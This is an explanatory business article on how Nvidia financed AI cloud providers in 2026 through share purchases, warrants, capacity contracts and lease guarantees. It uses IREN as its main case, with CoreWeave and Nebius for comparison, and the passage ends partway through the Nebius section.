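# How Nvidia used equity stakes, capacity purchases and guarantees to back AI cloud companies in 2026, with IREN as a case

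## What neoclouds are and why they need outside money

A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI computing power, usually on Nvidia chips that it buys largely with borrowed money. Nvidia's filings use the term "AI cloud". CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale are well-known examples. IREN, a former bitcoin miner that signed agreements with Nvidia in May 2026, is a more recent entrant. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, also became a financial backer of neoclouds during 2026. It took stakes in some, promised to rent capacity back from some, and guaranteed some of their leases.

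The sector is growing fast. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that its neocloud partners had about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025 and would have 8 by the end of 2026. A gigawatt is one billion watts. The industry measures data centers by power because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run.

### From a power connection to a bill

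A neocloud first needs a site with electricity. New grid connections can take years, which has given former bitcoin miners a chance to enter the business because they already held land and large power contracts. The company then builds or rents a data center with heavy electrical equipment and cooling. It orders graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and the networking that lets thousands of them act as one machine. The company can start billing only after engineers install and test the racks and load the software that divides the machine among customers.

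Neoclouds usually sell computing time by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. An AI lab might reserve a whole cluster for several years and pay whether or not it uses every hour. A start-up might rent a few dozen chips for a week at a higher hourly price. Almost all of a neocloud's costs are fixed by the time it rents out its chips, so unsold hours reduce its revenue much more than its costs. For example, a hypothetical neocloud with 10,000 GPUs priced at $3 an hour would bring in about $263 million a year if it sold every hour. Each ten percentage points of unsold time would reduce that by about $26 million, while its loan payments would stay the same.

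A landlord that leases only the building has a much steadier business. It provides what the industry calls land, power and shell (the site, the electricity supply and the building without the computers) and collects rent under a long lease. The tenant buys the chips and carries the risk that they become obsolete. Some companies lease out one building and run their own GPUs in the next, so an investor can't always tell from a company's label which risk it carries.

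Hyperscalers, very large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, also run data centers full of GPUs, and most of them rent computing power to others. They differ from neoclouds mainly in how they fund their data centers. A hyperscaler can buy chips with profits from advertising, software or retail, and it can borrow cheaply when it wants more money. Nvidia expects capital spending by the five largest to total nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. A neocloud has only one line of business, which mostly consumes cash in its early years.

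In return, neoclouds offer speed and focus. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first companies to have racks of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, running, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the company announcement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Kress also pointed out that a government may give a regional company land and power that it would never give a foreign hyperscaler. She named Firebird in Armenia, Yotta in India and Cassava Technologies in Africa among the firms building on that basis. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds when their own construction falls behind demand, so they are both customers and competitors.

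### What a gigawatt costs

The cost of a data center has two parts. Land, power and the building shell come first and last for decades. Chips and networking come second, cost more, and need replacing several times over the life of the building. Kress said one planned Ohio campus could be used for 20 years and go through several generations of equipment.

Nvidia recently put its revenue opportunity per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for its Hopper generation of chips, $25 billion for Blackwell, which made up most of its sales in mid-2026, and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin figure covers several kinds of processors and the networking between them, so part of the increase comes from Nvidia selling more of the equipment in each data center, including parts that customers used to buy elsewhere.

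Forty billion dollars is a floor for the cost of a Vera Rubin gigawatt, since it excludes the land, the building, the power equipment, the cooling and anything bought from other suppliers. It is also an estimate of what Nvidia could sell into a gigawatt, so a customer who buys only part of Nvidia's range would pay it less. If the cost falls in proportion to size, a modest 100-megawatt site needs about $4 billion of Nvidia equipment before it earns any revenue. The same power would have held $1.8 billion of equipment two generations earlier, so a neocloud filling the same building with current chips has to raise more than twice as much.

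### Why lenders stop short

Banks and credit funds lend large amounts to neoclouds, but they rarely cover the whole cost, because they might not recover all their money if the borrower failed.

GPUs are awkward collateral because they compete with every newer GPU, while a building with a power connection keeps much of its worth when a tenant leaves. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin processes 30 times as much per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, the generation before it, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token (a token is the small chunk of text that AI models read and write). Nvidia's figures probably reflect favorable workloads, but even a tenth of that gain on ordinary work would force owners of older chips to cut prices once enough of the new ones are available.

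As a hypothetical example, suppose a neocloud buys $4 billion of equipment, borrowing $3 billion of that and repaying the loan in equal parts over five years. After two years it fails, still owing $1.8 billion, and the equipment sells for 40% of its purchase price, or $1.6 billion. The lender is $200 million short. If it had lent only $2 billion, the remaining debt would be $1.2 billion and the sale would cover it. This risk leads a careful lender to ask someone else to put in money first.

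Nvidia disputes the premise. Kress called its hardware "productive, fungible, rentable, and durable", meaning that chips taken back from one customer can go to another and will keep earning for years. She also said that Nvidia computing power was fully utilized in every cloud the company serves. This is evidence that customers were still renting older chips in August 2026, but there was a shortage at the time, and buyers who could not get the newest chips took what was available. Nvidia expects supply to remain the bottleneck at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. But a five-year loan signed in 2026 runs until 2031, and nobody yet knows what this equipment would rent for in a glut.

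Neoclouds also tend to depend on a few customers. A new data center often has one large tenant or a handful, so if the biggest one leaves, most of the income goes too. According to Kress, lenders typically want a single long-term commitment covering a site's entire capacity before they will finance it on its own. Leasing the whole site to one company meets that requirement, but it leaves nothing to sell to the many smaller customers who might pay more, and it makes the loan depend on that one company's finances. That can be a risk even when the tenant is one of the AI labs that want the most capacity. Kress said the leading labs were growing faster than their balance sheets could support and lacked the investment-grade financing capacity needed to secure data centers by themselves.

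Rating agencies call borrowers "investment grade" when they consider them fairly unlikely to default, which means a rating of BBB- or better on Standard & Poor's scale. Many insurers and pension funds hold mostly debt of that quality. Most neoclouds are rated lower or have no rating, so they borrow from a smaller pool of lenders and pay higher interest. A strong customer can partly make up for this, because the lender then relies on the customer's contract for repayment. A hyperscaler's long lease of GPUs can be worth more to a lender than anything the neocloud owns.

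### The ways to fill the gap

The money or credit that lenders want to see can take several forms. Equity is money that investors put into a company in exchange for shares, with no promise of repayment. Debt is money that the company must repay with interest on a schedule, and lenders have first claim on its assets if it fails. A warrant, or share purchase right, gives its holder the option to buy new shares from the company at a fixed price until a set date. A guarantee is an outsider's promise to make defined payments if the company that owes them does not. A capacity backstop is Nvidia's promise to pay for computing capacity that a neocloud's other customers do not take.

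These differ in when cash moves. A share purchase gives the neocloud money at once. A warrant brings in nothing until the holder uses it, which normally happens only if the share price has risen above the fixed price. Guarantees and backstops may never cost Nvidia anything, and their value to the neocloud depends on how much a bank will lend because of them. The backstop also meets the demand for a long-term tenant. It assures a minimum income on part of the site, so the neocloud can sell the rest to whomever it likes. In return, Nvidia asks for a share of the revenue above that minimum.

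Few other suppliers could offer support on this scale. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) generated $74.4 billion in cash from operations and spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. The $42.4 billion includes investments in AI labs and other companies as well as neoclouds.

### Why Nvidia cares

In the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion, up 117% from a year earlier. Hyperscale customers accounted for $48.7 billion. The other $40.3 billion, or 45%, came from a category that includes neoclouds, which Nvidia calls ACIE (AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise). ACIE revenue rose 25% from the previous quarter, while hyperscale revenue rose 13%. Kress expected non-hyperscale customers to make up roughly half of the data center business.

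Nvidia has another reason to want that half to do well. The largest hyperscalers design their own AI chips, such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia, which can replace chips they might have bought from Nvidia. They are still enormous buyers, and Amazon's cloud division agreed in August 2026 to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. But their own chips give them an alternative when they negotiate with Nvidia. Kress described the market beyond the hyperscalers as customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". Neoclouds also let Nvidia reach that market without running a large public cloud that competes with its biggest buyers.

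The next quarter doesn't clearly fit a shift toward smaller customers. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, splits this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from ACIE. On those figures, hyperscalers supplied about $11 billion of the increase and ACIE about $7 billion, although Nvidia had told investors to expect ACIE to drive most of the growth. ACIE's share slipped to 44%. One quarter isn't enough to establish a trend, especially when chips are scarce and Nvidia has some say over who gets them first.

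ACIE is also much broader than neoclouds, so treating all its revenue as neocloud revenue would overstate how much depends on them. It includes carmakers, banks, manufacturers and drug companies that buy systems for their own premises. Kress put such sales at $8 billion in the automotive industry over twelve months and $7 billion in financial services, manufacturing and health care combined, or an average of a little under $4 billion a quarter. ACIE also includes national AI projects, although most of that money reaches Nvidia through regional neoclouds.

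Nvidia does not publish a figure for neoclouds alone, but its capacity numbers allow a rough check. The 5 gigawatts added during 2026, at the Blackwell rate of $25 billion per gigawatt, would be roughly $125 billion of equipment in a year. ACIE brought in $87.8 billion over the July and October quarters. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because Nvidia may book a sale months before the chips go live and the added capacity mixes several chip generations. Still, neoclouds are very probably the largest part of ACIE.

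Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics chip market, attributes ACIE's growth in the July quarter to AI start-ups, enterprises and governments, among others. Kress credited neoclouds adding capacity to serve those same groups. Both can be right, because neoclouds buy the chips and rent them to these customers. Kress also listed hyperscalers among the neoclouds' customers, so when Microsoft or Meta rents GPUs from a neocloud, the chips can count as ACIE revenue even though the demand came from a hyperscaler.

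## The May 2026 agreement between Nvidia and IREN

IREN is an Australian company listed on Nasdaq. It started as a bitcoin miner, running specialized machines that earn newly created bitcoin for processing transactions. Mining gave it land, grid connections and experience running sites that use a lot of power. On May 7, 2026, IREN and Nvidia announced a partnership with three parts: a $3.4 billion contract under which Nvidia rents computing power from IREN, a right for Nvidia to buy up to $2.1 billion of new IREN shares, and a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers.

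The contract is the only part of the agreement that requires Nvidia to pay anything, and only if IREN delivers the computing power. IREN must issue the shares if Nvidia exercises its purchase right and regulators allow it, but Nvidia may never exercise it. The 5-gigawatt plan doesn't require either company to build or buy anything. So Nvidia has not committed to spend $5.5 billion, much less to order 5 gigawatts of capacity.

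### The cloud contract

IREN set out the main terms in its *Form 8-K* (2026) of May 7, a notice that companies listed in the US file after an important event. IREN will install air-cooled Blackwell GPUs in 60 megawatts of existing data centers at its campus in Childress, Texas. It expects the service to start ramping up in early 2027. The $3.4 billion averages $680 million a year over five years.

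As IREN describes the contract, Nvidia is an ordinary customer. It rents the capacity outright, which a capacity backstop would not require. IREN did not disclose a price per GPU-hour, any prepayment or Nvidia's cancellation rights in the announcement. In its *Form 8-K* (2026) of August 27, which covers its annual results, IREN warned investors that, for its customer contracts in general, late delivery or service failures could reduce or delay payments, or even let a customer terminate.

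A supplier can subsidize a customer by overpaying for its services, and the prices IREN has disclosed allow a rough check for overpayment. Nvidia will pay about $11.3 million a year per megawatt for 60 megawatts. IREN's earlier $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft should bring in about $1.9 billion a year from four 50-megawatt deployments, or a little under $10 million per megawatt. The Microsoft figure counts only the power that reaches the computers. If Nvidia's 60 megawatts also include cooling and other overheads, as IREN's site figures in May seem to, the computers get perhaps 40 megawatts and Nvidia pays about $17 million a year for each.

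By August, IREN was reporting more than $20 million per megawatt on recent three-year contracts. That must be a yearly figure, since IREN expected the revenue to cover the cost of the GPUs in about two years. Nvidia's price therefore falls between those of the older and newer deals. It looks like a market price at a time of rising rents, but the contracts differ in length, chips, services and prepayments, so the comparison can't rule out a modest subsidy.

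To serve the contract, an IREN subsidiary agreed on May 19 to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion, according to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the purchase. IREN guaranteed the payments unconditionally. The price includes servers, storage, networking, installation and warranties. Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt of Blackwell capacity uses $25 billion of its equipment. At that rate, 60 megawatts would use about $1.5 billion of Nvidia equipment, so most of what IREN pays Dell probably goes on to Nvidia.

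This resembles circular financing, because Nvidia's commitment supports a purchase of Nvidia's products. But Nvidia gets computing power for its money, and the payments run on different schedules. IREN has to pay Dell within 30 days of each shipment, while Nvidia pays IREN over five years, starting in 2027 if all goes to plan. IREN has to fund the purchase in the meantime.

The hardware costs 47% of the contract's revenue, which leaves about $1.8 billion over five years for electricity, staff, the building, interest and any profit. If IREN misses its deadlines badly enough to lose the contract, it still owes Dell for the hardware and has to find another customer for the GPUs. If it fulfills the contract, it will own five-year-old chips in 2032 that may still earn revenue.

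### The 5-gigawatt plan

In their joint announcement (Nvidia, 2026), Nvidia and IREN said they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of data centers over time. The sites would follow DSX, Nvidia's design for large AI data centers. The companies set no minimum, timetable or price. Nvidia placed no order under the plan and promised no financing or reserved supply of chips.

The plan's 5 gigawatts matches all the power IREN had secured across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, so it covers nearly everything the company could build. The cloud contract's 60 megawatts are 1.2% of that total. In May, IREN targeted 480 megawatts in its 2026 expansion and 1,210 megawatts, about a quarter of the 5 gigawatts, in its 2027 expansion. The rest would come in 2028 or later.

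The cost makes the plan even harder to achieve. Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity would hold $40 billion of its equipment, so 5 gigawatts would hold $200 billion. At the Blackwell rate of $25 billion per gigawatt, the total would still be $125 billion. IREN's total revenue in the year to June 2026 was $707 million.

The companies expect to concentrate future deployments at Sweetwater, a 2-gigawatt campus in Texas that they hope will be the flagship for Nvidia's design. According to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, IREN planned to connect the 1.4-gigawatt Sweetwater 1 substation in April 2026 and the 600-megawatt Sweetwater 2 in late 2027. IREN reported in May that it had energized the first substation on schedule. The company still has to put up buildings, install chips and find customers for them.

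A plan without obligations can still have some value. Chips are scarce, and a company that builds to Nvidia's design might hope for good access to new ones. IREN can also cite the partnership to lenders and customers, but it can't borrow against a statement of intent the way it can against a signed contract.

### The right to buy shares

Nvidia has a five-year right to buy up to 30 million new IREN shares at $70 each. IREN's May announcement summarized the securities purchase agreement in a single footnote. The number of shares is subject to "certain adjustments" and the purchase is subject to regulatory limits, but IREN did not specify the adjustments or the limits.

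Adjustment clauses usually protect the holder if a company splits its shares or makes a large payout to shareholders. The regulatory conditions could involve merger review or foreign investment rules, in the United States or Australia, but that is a guess. IREN also did not disclose a vesting schedule, which sets the dates or milestones that must be reached before the holder can use each part of a right. Nvidia might be able to buy all 30 million shares at once, or it might have to wait. It is also slightly unclear whether Nvidia already held the right, because IREN wrote in the main text that it had "issued" the right and in the footnote that it had "agreed to sell" it.

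Exercising the right would be worth nothing to Nvidia at a share price of $70 or below, because it could buy the same shares on the market for the same price or less. At $100 Nvidia would gain $30 a share, or $0.9 billion, and at $150 it would gain $80 a share, or $2.4 billion.

The right has value even when the shares trade below $70, because the price could rise before 2031. Suppose the shares are equally likely to be worth $20 or $120 in five years. A firm commitment to buy at $70 would be worth nothing on average, because the possible gain and loss are both $50 a share. With the right, Nvidia would still make $50 a share, or $1.5 billion, if the shares were worth $120, but it wouldn't have to buy them if they were worth $20. The right is therefore worth $750 million on average, before any discount for the wait.

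The Black-Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing options, extends this reasoning to a range of future prices. IREN's shares stood at $55.15 on May 11, four days after the announcement. With that price, five years to run, a 4% interest rate, no dividends and annual volatility (a measure of how much the price swings) of 80%, the formula gives about $34 a share, or $1.0 billion for the whole right. With volatility of 50%, it gives about $23 a share, or $0.7 billion. Undisclosed vesting terms or a regulatory obstacle would make the right worth less.

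Nvidia appears to have paid IREN little or nothing upfront for the right to buy 30 million shares at $70 each. Those shares would come to $2.1 billion, and IREN put its total proceeds from a full exercise at about the same amount. IREN gets no cash for GPUs from the right until Nvidia exercises it.

In May, IREN's shareholders therefore gave up value to Nvidia, presumably in return for the contract and the partnership. By the estimates above, the right was worth 20% to 30% of the total revenue IREN expects from the contract. It resembles a rebate in shares, except that its size depends on how well IREN does.

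IREN may also wait a long time for the $2.1 billion. Even if the shares rose well above $70, Nvidia would have little financial reason to exercise before 2031. Exercising early would mean paying sooner than necessary and giving up the remaining time to decide. IREN pays no dividends, so Nvidia would lose no income by waiting. It might still exercise early to gain votes at shareholder meetings or to give IREN money when it needed some.

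Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company. IREN's net loss in the September quarter was $263 million, or 66 cents a share, which implies an average of about 398 million shares. Another 30 million would bring the total to about 428 million and give Nvidia 7.0%. An investor who owned 1% of IREN would own 0.93% afterwards.

The loss in value would be smaller than the loss in ownership, because IREN would get $70 for each new share. If the shares traded at $100 and investors hadn't yet allowed for the new ones, IREN would be worth $39.8 billion before the exercise and $41.9 billion after it. Each of the 428 million shares would then be worth about $97.90, or 2% less. At a share price of $150, the loss would be just under 4%.

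### What a strong customer is worth to lenders

The agreement immediately gave IREN a customer that lenders trust. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September-quarter results, divides IREN's backlog of signed business by customer. Microsoft accounted for $9.6 billion, Nvidia for $3.4 billion, and AI developers, frontier labs and sales partners for $7.2 billion. About $13 billion came from investment-grade customers. Microsoft's and Nvidia's shares add up to that amount, so IREN probably has no other significant investment-grade customer.

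Two loans from the summer suggest how much customers' credit ratings affect IREN's borrowing costs. IREN borrowed $3.6 billion for the GPUs in its Microsoft contract at an average interest rate of 6.0%. It borrowed $2.4 billion at a fixed 9.0% for an expansion at Mackenzie, in Canada, from a group led by the investment firms Blue Owl and Pacific Investment Management Company. The Mackenzie loan supports work for customers without investment-grade ratings. The extra three percentage points add $72 million a year in interest on $2.4 billion, although some of the difference may come from the loans' other terms.

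If lenders treated Nvidia like Microsoft, IREN could get a similar rate reduction on a loan for the Dell purchase. Borrowing the full $1.6 billion at 6% instead of 9% would save about $48 million in the first year. In May IREN was still arranging that loan. In the August earnings call transcript, *IREN Limited*, management reported $6.5 billion of GPU financing over three months. Nearly all of it came from the Microsoft loan and a $2.8 billion group of loans that includes Mackenzie. So by August there was no public interest rate for a loan to IREN backed by Nvidia's contract.

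IREN's first big fundraising after the announcement was a sale of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The sale did not depend on any one contract. IREN priced the notes on May 11, planning to sell $2.6 billion, and the buyers used an option to take another $400 million. According to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the sale, the notes pay 1.00% interest and run until December 2033. Investors can convert them at about $73.07 a share, nearly a third above the share price at the time. They generally cannot convert before September 2033 unless certain events happen first.

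The notes gave investors a right similar to Nvidia's, but in exchange the investors lent IREN $3.0 billion at 1% interest. If a plain loan would have cost IREN 9%, the rate at Mackenzie, they gave up about $240 million a year in interest for the chance to convert the notes into shares. Nvidia obtained a right to buy shares at a slightly lower price without lending or investing anything up front.

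Converting the notes at the initial rate would create about 41 million shares. Those shares and Nvidia's 30 million would together make up about 15% of the enlarged company, excluding any shares from IREN's older convertible notes. IREN spent $201.3 million on capped calls, which are contracts with banks that offset dilution from the new notes while the share price is below $110.30. The capped calls do not offset dilution from Nvidia's right.

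The timing suggests that the Nvidia deal helped sell the notes, and buyers wanted more of them. But IREN already had the Microsoft contract, which is almost three times as large as Nvidia's, so some of the demand would have existed without the Nvidia deal.

The Mackenzie loan, which covered 90% of the cost of the GPUs, is also evidence that IREN could raise money without Nvidia's backing. IREN said in its August results that recent customers had agreed to prepay 45% to 55% of the cost of the GPUs they would use. Together, the loan and prepayments more than covered the cost of the GPUs and left some money for the buildings. The 9% interest rate was high, but lenders made the loan even though the customers had no investment-grade rating.

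Nvidia's payments of $680 million a year are less than 1% of the cash it generated from operations in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. In return it gets computing power at a fixed price, a hardware sale through Dell, the right to buy shares, and a partner that plans to build around its designs on some of the scarcest sites in the industry. If IREN failed, its lenders and shareholders would lose far more than Nvidia, which would lose a supplier of computing power and a right it paid little or nothing for.

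### From bitcoin to AI cloud

IREN had begun moving out of mining before Nvidia became involved. The table shows its quarterly revenue in millions of dollars. The figures come from Quartr's summary, IREN's results and, for the latest quarter, EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026). The December 2025 figures are IREN's totals for the fiscal year minus the other three quarters.

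| Quarter ending | Bitcoin mining | AI cloud |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2025 | 232.9 | 7.3 |
| December 2025 | 167.4 | 17.4 |
| March 2026 | 111.2 | 33.6 |
| June 2026 | 66.7 | 70.5 |
| September 2026 | 28 | 200 |

IREN's AI cloud revenue overtook its mining revenue in the quarter to June 2026 and was seven times as large in the quarter to September. But total revenue in that quarter was about 5% lower than a year earlier, because IREN removes mining machines, and loses their income, before it installs GPUs and bills for them. A fall in the bitcoin price over part of this period made the drop steeper.

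The change also made much of IREN's mining equipment worthless to it, because the company had found a better use for the electricity. In the fiscal year to June 2026, IREN wrote down the value of its assets by $638.8 million, mostly because of the machines it was taking out of service. These write-downs used no cash, since IREN had already paid for the machines, but they account for most of its $702.6 million net loss.

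IREN reported an 86% gross margin on AI cloud services in the September quarter but made a net loss of $263 million. Gross margin is a poor guide to profit for a company with low running costs per GPU and very large upfront costs. A better test will be whether rent from the GPUs now on order covers their depreciation and interest, once they have been running long enough to tell.

IREN needs much more money before then. According to 金融界, it had $5.8 billion in cash at the end of September, some of it restricted, and its debts exceeded its cash by $4.4 billion. It planned to spend another $15 billion by June 2027 and still had to raise $6 billion of that. If Nvidia exercised its right in full, the money would cover about a third of the $6 billion, but IREN can't make Nvidia exercise it.

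### Construction and delivery

Nvidia's contract had probably produced no revenue by the end of September. The full $3.4 billion was still in IREN's backlog, and the company had never planned to start before early 2027. IREN's record on other projects is therefore the best available evidence of whether it will deliver to Nvidia on time.

The Microsoft contract is IREN's largest test. It requires four liquid-cooled data centers at Childress, called Horizon 1 to 4, each with 50 megawatts for computers. IREN delivered Horizon 1 in August 2026, about 14 months after breaking ground. 金融界 compares this with an industry benchmark of 18 months for construction alone, without GPUs. That is fast for a company that had little experience with liquid-cooled GPU clusters, though the comparison favors IREN and covers only one building.

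At the time, IREN was commissioning Horizon 2 and was in late-stage construction on the other two, with all three due in the December quarter. In early November, it pushed back a related target of $4 billion in annualized run-rate revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, with a possible extension to the end of February. This measure multiplies the hourly price of GPUs under contract by all the hours in a year, so it can far exceed reported revenue. Bannon (2026), in *What IREN (IREN) Said on Its Q1 Earnings Call*, reported that co-chief executive Daniel Roberts attributed the delay to a design change requested by a customer and to the timing of suppliers' deliveries.

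A delay of one or two months is minor for a project of this size, and a customer who changes the design shares the responsibility. The bigger concern is how far IREN still was from its targets. It put its operating run-rate at $1 billion in late August and gave the same rounded figure in November, so it had to quadruple that rate in about three months. At the end of September it was running 93 megawatts of computers, up from 41 in June, while its goal for its 2026 capacity was about 300.

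IREN also raised its target from $3.4 billion in late 2025 to $3.7 billion in early May and $4 billion in August, so it is behind schedule on a higher target than its original one. Higher rents probably explain part of the increase.

The $4 billion excludes the Nvidia contract, which would add about $0.7 billion. Nvidia's GPUs will go into existing air-cooled buildings, so IREN doesn't have to finish new liquid-cooled ones first. But IREN plans to install them in early 2027, when it now also expects to be completing the delayed work at the same campus. A further delay could mean that both projects need the same engineers and electricians at once.

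The 5-gigawatt plan had progressed less. In November, 金融界 listed Sweetwater 1 among several sites where IREN had a combined 0.8 gigawatts under construction. IREN had secured more than 5 gigawatts of power and described a further 35 gigawatts of possible projects as speculative because it had not signed grid connection agreements for them. It also had a $7.2 billion backlog from AI developers and other customers outside the two large contracts. That backlog will also bring Nvidia revenue from chip sales, since IREN builds with Nvidia GPUs, but it doesn't make the 5-gigawatt plan a commitment.

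By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Nvidia had bought any shares under its right, and it had good reason not to. After IREN's share price fell sharply in the autumn, EconoTimes reported that Cantor Fitzgerald had cut its target price from $99 to $47, Macquarie from $90 to $55 and HC Wainwright from $74 to $56. Goldman Sachs cut its target from $50 to $30. All four new targets were below $70, a level that three of the earlier ones had exceeded.

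Analysts' targets are a weak guide to a volatile share's price in 2031, and Nvidia's right to buy shares keeps some value while it has years left. At a hypothetical share price of $40, with about four and a half years left and the same 80% volatility, the Black-Scholes estimate of the right's value is about $0.6 billion. That value belongs to Nvidia, however, and IREN is unlikely to receive any of the $2.1 billion if its shares never rise above $70 before the right expires in May 2031.

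## Shares and warrants in other computing providers

IREN gets no cash from Nvidia's right to buy its shares unless Nvidia exercises that right. In early 2026, Nvidia invested about $2 billion upfront in each of two other neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. Each planned more than 5 gigawatts of new data centers running on Nvidia equipment.

| 2026 date | Company | Instrument | Shares and price | Money | Linked plan |
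|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 26 | CoreWeave | Ordinary share purchase | 22.9 million at $87.20 | $2 billion, paid | More than 5 GW by 2030 |
| March 11 | Nebius | Pre-funded warrant | 21.1 million at about $95 | About $2 billion, paid | More than 5 GW by the end of 2030 |
| May 7 | IREN | Warrant | 30 million at $70 | Up to $2.1 billion, at Nvidia's option | Up to 5 GW, no date |
| October | Firmus | Not settled | Not settled | Hundreds of millions of dollars, in talks | Not settled |

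Nvidia already had a stake in Firmus, an Australian AI cloud company. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, relayed a report by the news site The Information that the two companies were discussing a possible further investment after Firmus called off its stock market listing.

Nvidia has also invested in Nscale, a British neocloud, and Lambda, an American one. Other investors took part in the same funding rounds, so the total raised in a round is a poor guide to Nvidia's own stake. Nvidia supports SB Energy, the developer of the planned Ohio campus, mainly by guaranteeing leases.

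### The CoreWeave purchase

CoreWeave, one of the leading neoclouds, runs dozens of data centers. On January 26, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Nvidia had bought $2 billion of its Class A common stock at $87.20 a share. The price seems to have been about 6% below the previous close. At that discount, Nvidia paid a little under $130 million less than the shares' market value, at the expense of CoreWeave's other shareholders. Investors who buy a large block of new shares often get a discount of roughly this size.

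The timing probably mattered more to CoreWeave than the discount. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia buys $2B worth of CoreWeave's stock to accelerate AI factory buildout* (2026), CoreWeave's shares had fallen 30% since October, and investors were worried about its reliance on high-interest debt. Selling $2 billion of shares to the public then might have pushed the price down further. The shares rose just over 5% on the day Nvidia's purchase was announced. If the discount was 6%, Nvidia's new shares were then worth about 12% more than it had paid, a paper gain of roughly $230 million.

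CoreWeave did not disclose Nvidia's total stake after the purchase. SiliconANGLE put the earlier stake at 6.6% but mistakenly wrote that Nvidia had paid $6.3 billion for it in September 2025. The $6.3 billion was a contract for cloud capacity, as SiliconANGLE (2026) correctly reported in March, so adding it to the $2 billion would greatly overstate how much Nvidia has spent on CoreWeave's shares.

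Besides the share sale, the companies said they "intend to" work together in several ways. CoreWeave would build and run the 5 gigawatts of data centers, and Nvidia would use its financial strength to help CoreWeave get land, power and building shells sooner. CoreWeave would also be an early user of Nvidia's new Rubin chip platform, Vera central processor and BlueField storage system. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips but is much weaker in central processors and storage, so a large early customer for those products is useful to it.

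Nvidia also agreed to test CoreWeave's software for running large clusters, with the aim of including it in the reference designs that Nvidia gives to other clouds and to businesses. That could let CoreWeave earn money from data centers it does not own. But CoreWeave warned investors that the further agreements needed for all this "may not be completed" or might have different terms. Nvidia has completed the $2 billion purchase, though the 5 gigawatts are a plan, as they are at IREN.

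Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) described the purchase as the latest example of circular financing. This is fair in that CoreWeave buys large numbers of Nvidia chips and now has $2 billion more to spend. Even if it spends all of that on land and buildings, it can put $2 billion of its other money toward chips. However, the amount is small relative to the plan. SiliconANGLE cited a Barron's estimate that 5 gigawatts would cost more than $250 billion, of which Nvidia's purchase would cover less than 0.8%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise told CNBC that the company was investing "a small percentage" of the money needed.

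### How $2 billion can support a larger purchase

Two billion dollars of equity can pay for much more than $2 billion of equipment, because lenders will add to it. If lenders cover a fixed fraction of the cost, the total purchase equals the equity divided by the fraction they don't cover.

The table is an illustration with assumed lending terms, and does not describe CoreWeave's actual loans. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

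| Part of the cost that lenders cover | Equity | Loans | Total purchase |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |

If lenders cover 70% to 80% of the cost, $2 billion can support $6.7 billion to $10 billion of total spending. The 90% row matches the terms of IREN's Mackenzie loan. But that loan covered only GPUs, and the customers there were also paying a large part of the cost in advance, so a neocloud can't count on such terms for a whole site.

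Even with the loans, $6.7 billion to $10 billion would pay for only 0.13 to 0.2 gigawatts of the planned 5, at $50 billion per gigawatt (the Barron's figure divided by five). On the same lending terms, the full plan would need $50 billion to $75 billion of equity. CoreWeave would have to get nearly all of that from other investors or from its own future profits.

Nvidia's gross profit on equipment sales could more than cover the loss of its entire $2 billion investment. Its equipment accounts for $25 billion to $40 billion of the cost of each gigawatt, or 50% to 80% of the assumed total. A purchase of $6.7 billion to $10 billion might therefore include $3.3 billion to $8 billion of Nvidia products. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). At that margin,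 the sales would bring in $2.5 billion to $6 billion of gross profit.

That only works if the investment leads to sales that Nvidia would not have made anyway. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell whatever CoreWeave doesn't buy to someone else, so its money mostly influences which company gets the chips. The investment is more likely to add to total sales later, if supply catches up with demand and fewer neoclouds can raise money. By then CoreWeave might have sites ready for more chips because of the money it received in 2026.

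Borrowing also makes losses larger. If lenders cover 80% of the cost, a 20% fall in the value of the equipment wipes out the equity, unless the company has paid down some of its debt. If they cover 70%, it takes a 30% fall. GPUs could easily lose that much value in a couple of years, so the neocloud needs to repay its loans at least as fast as its chips lose value.

### Cash now or cash later

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, emerged from the Russian internet group Yandex after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its deal with Nvidia is called a warrant but works almost like CoreWeave's. Nebius announced in a notice to investors, *Private Placement of Pre-Funded Warrant* (2026), that it would receive about $2 billion and that the exercise price was $0.0001 a share.

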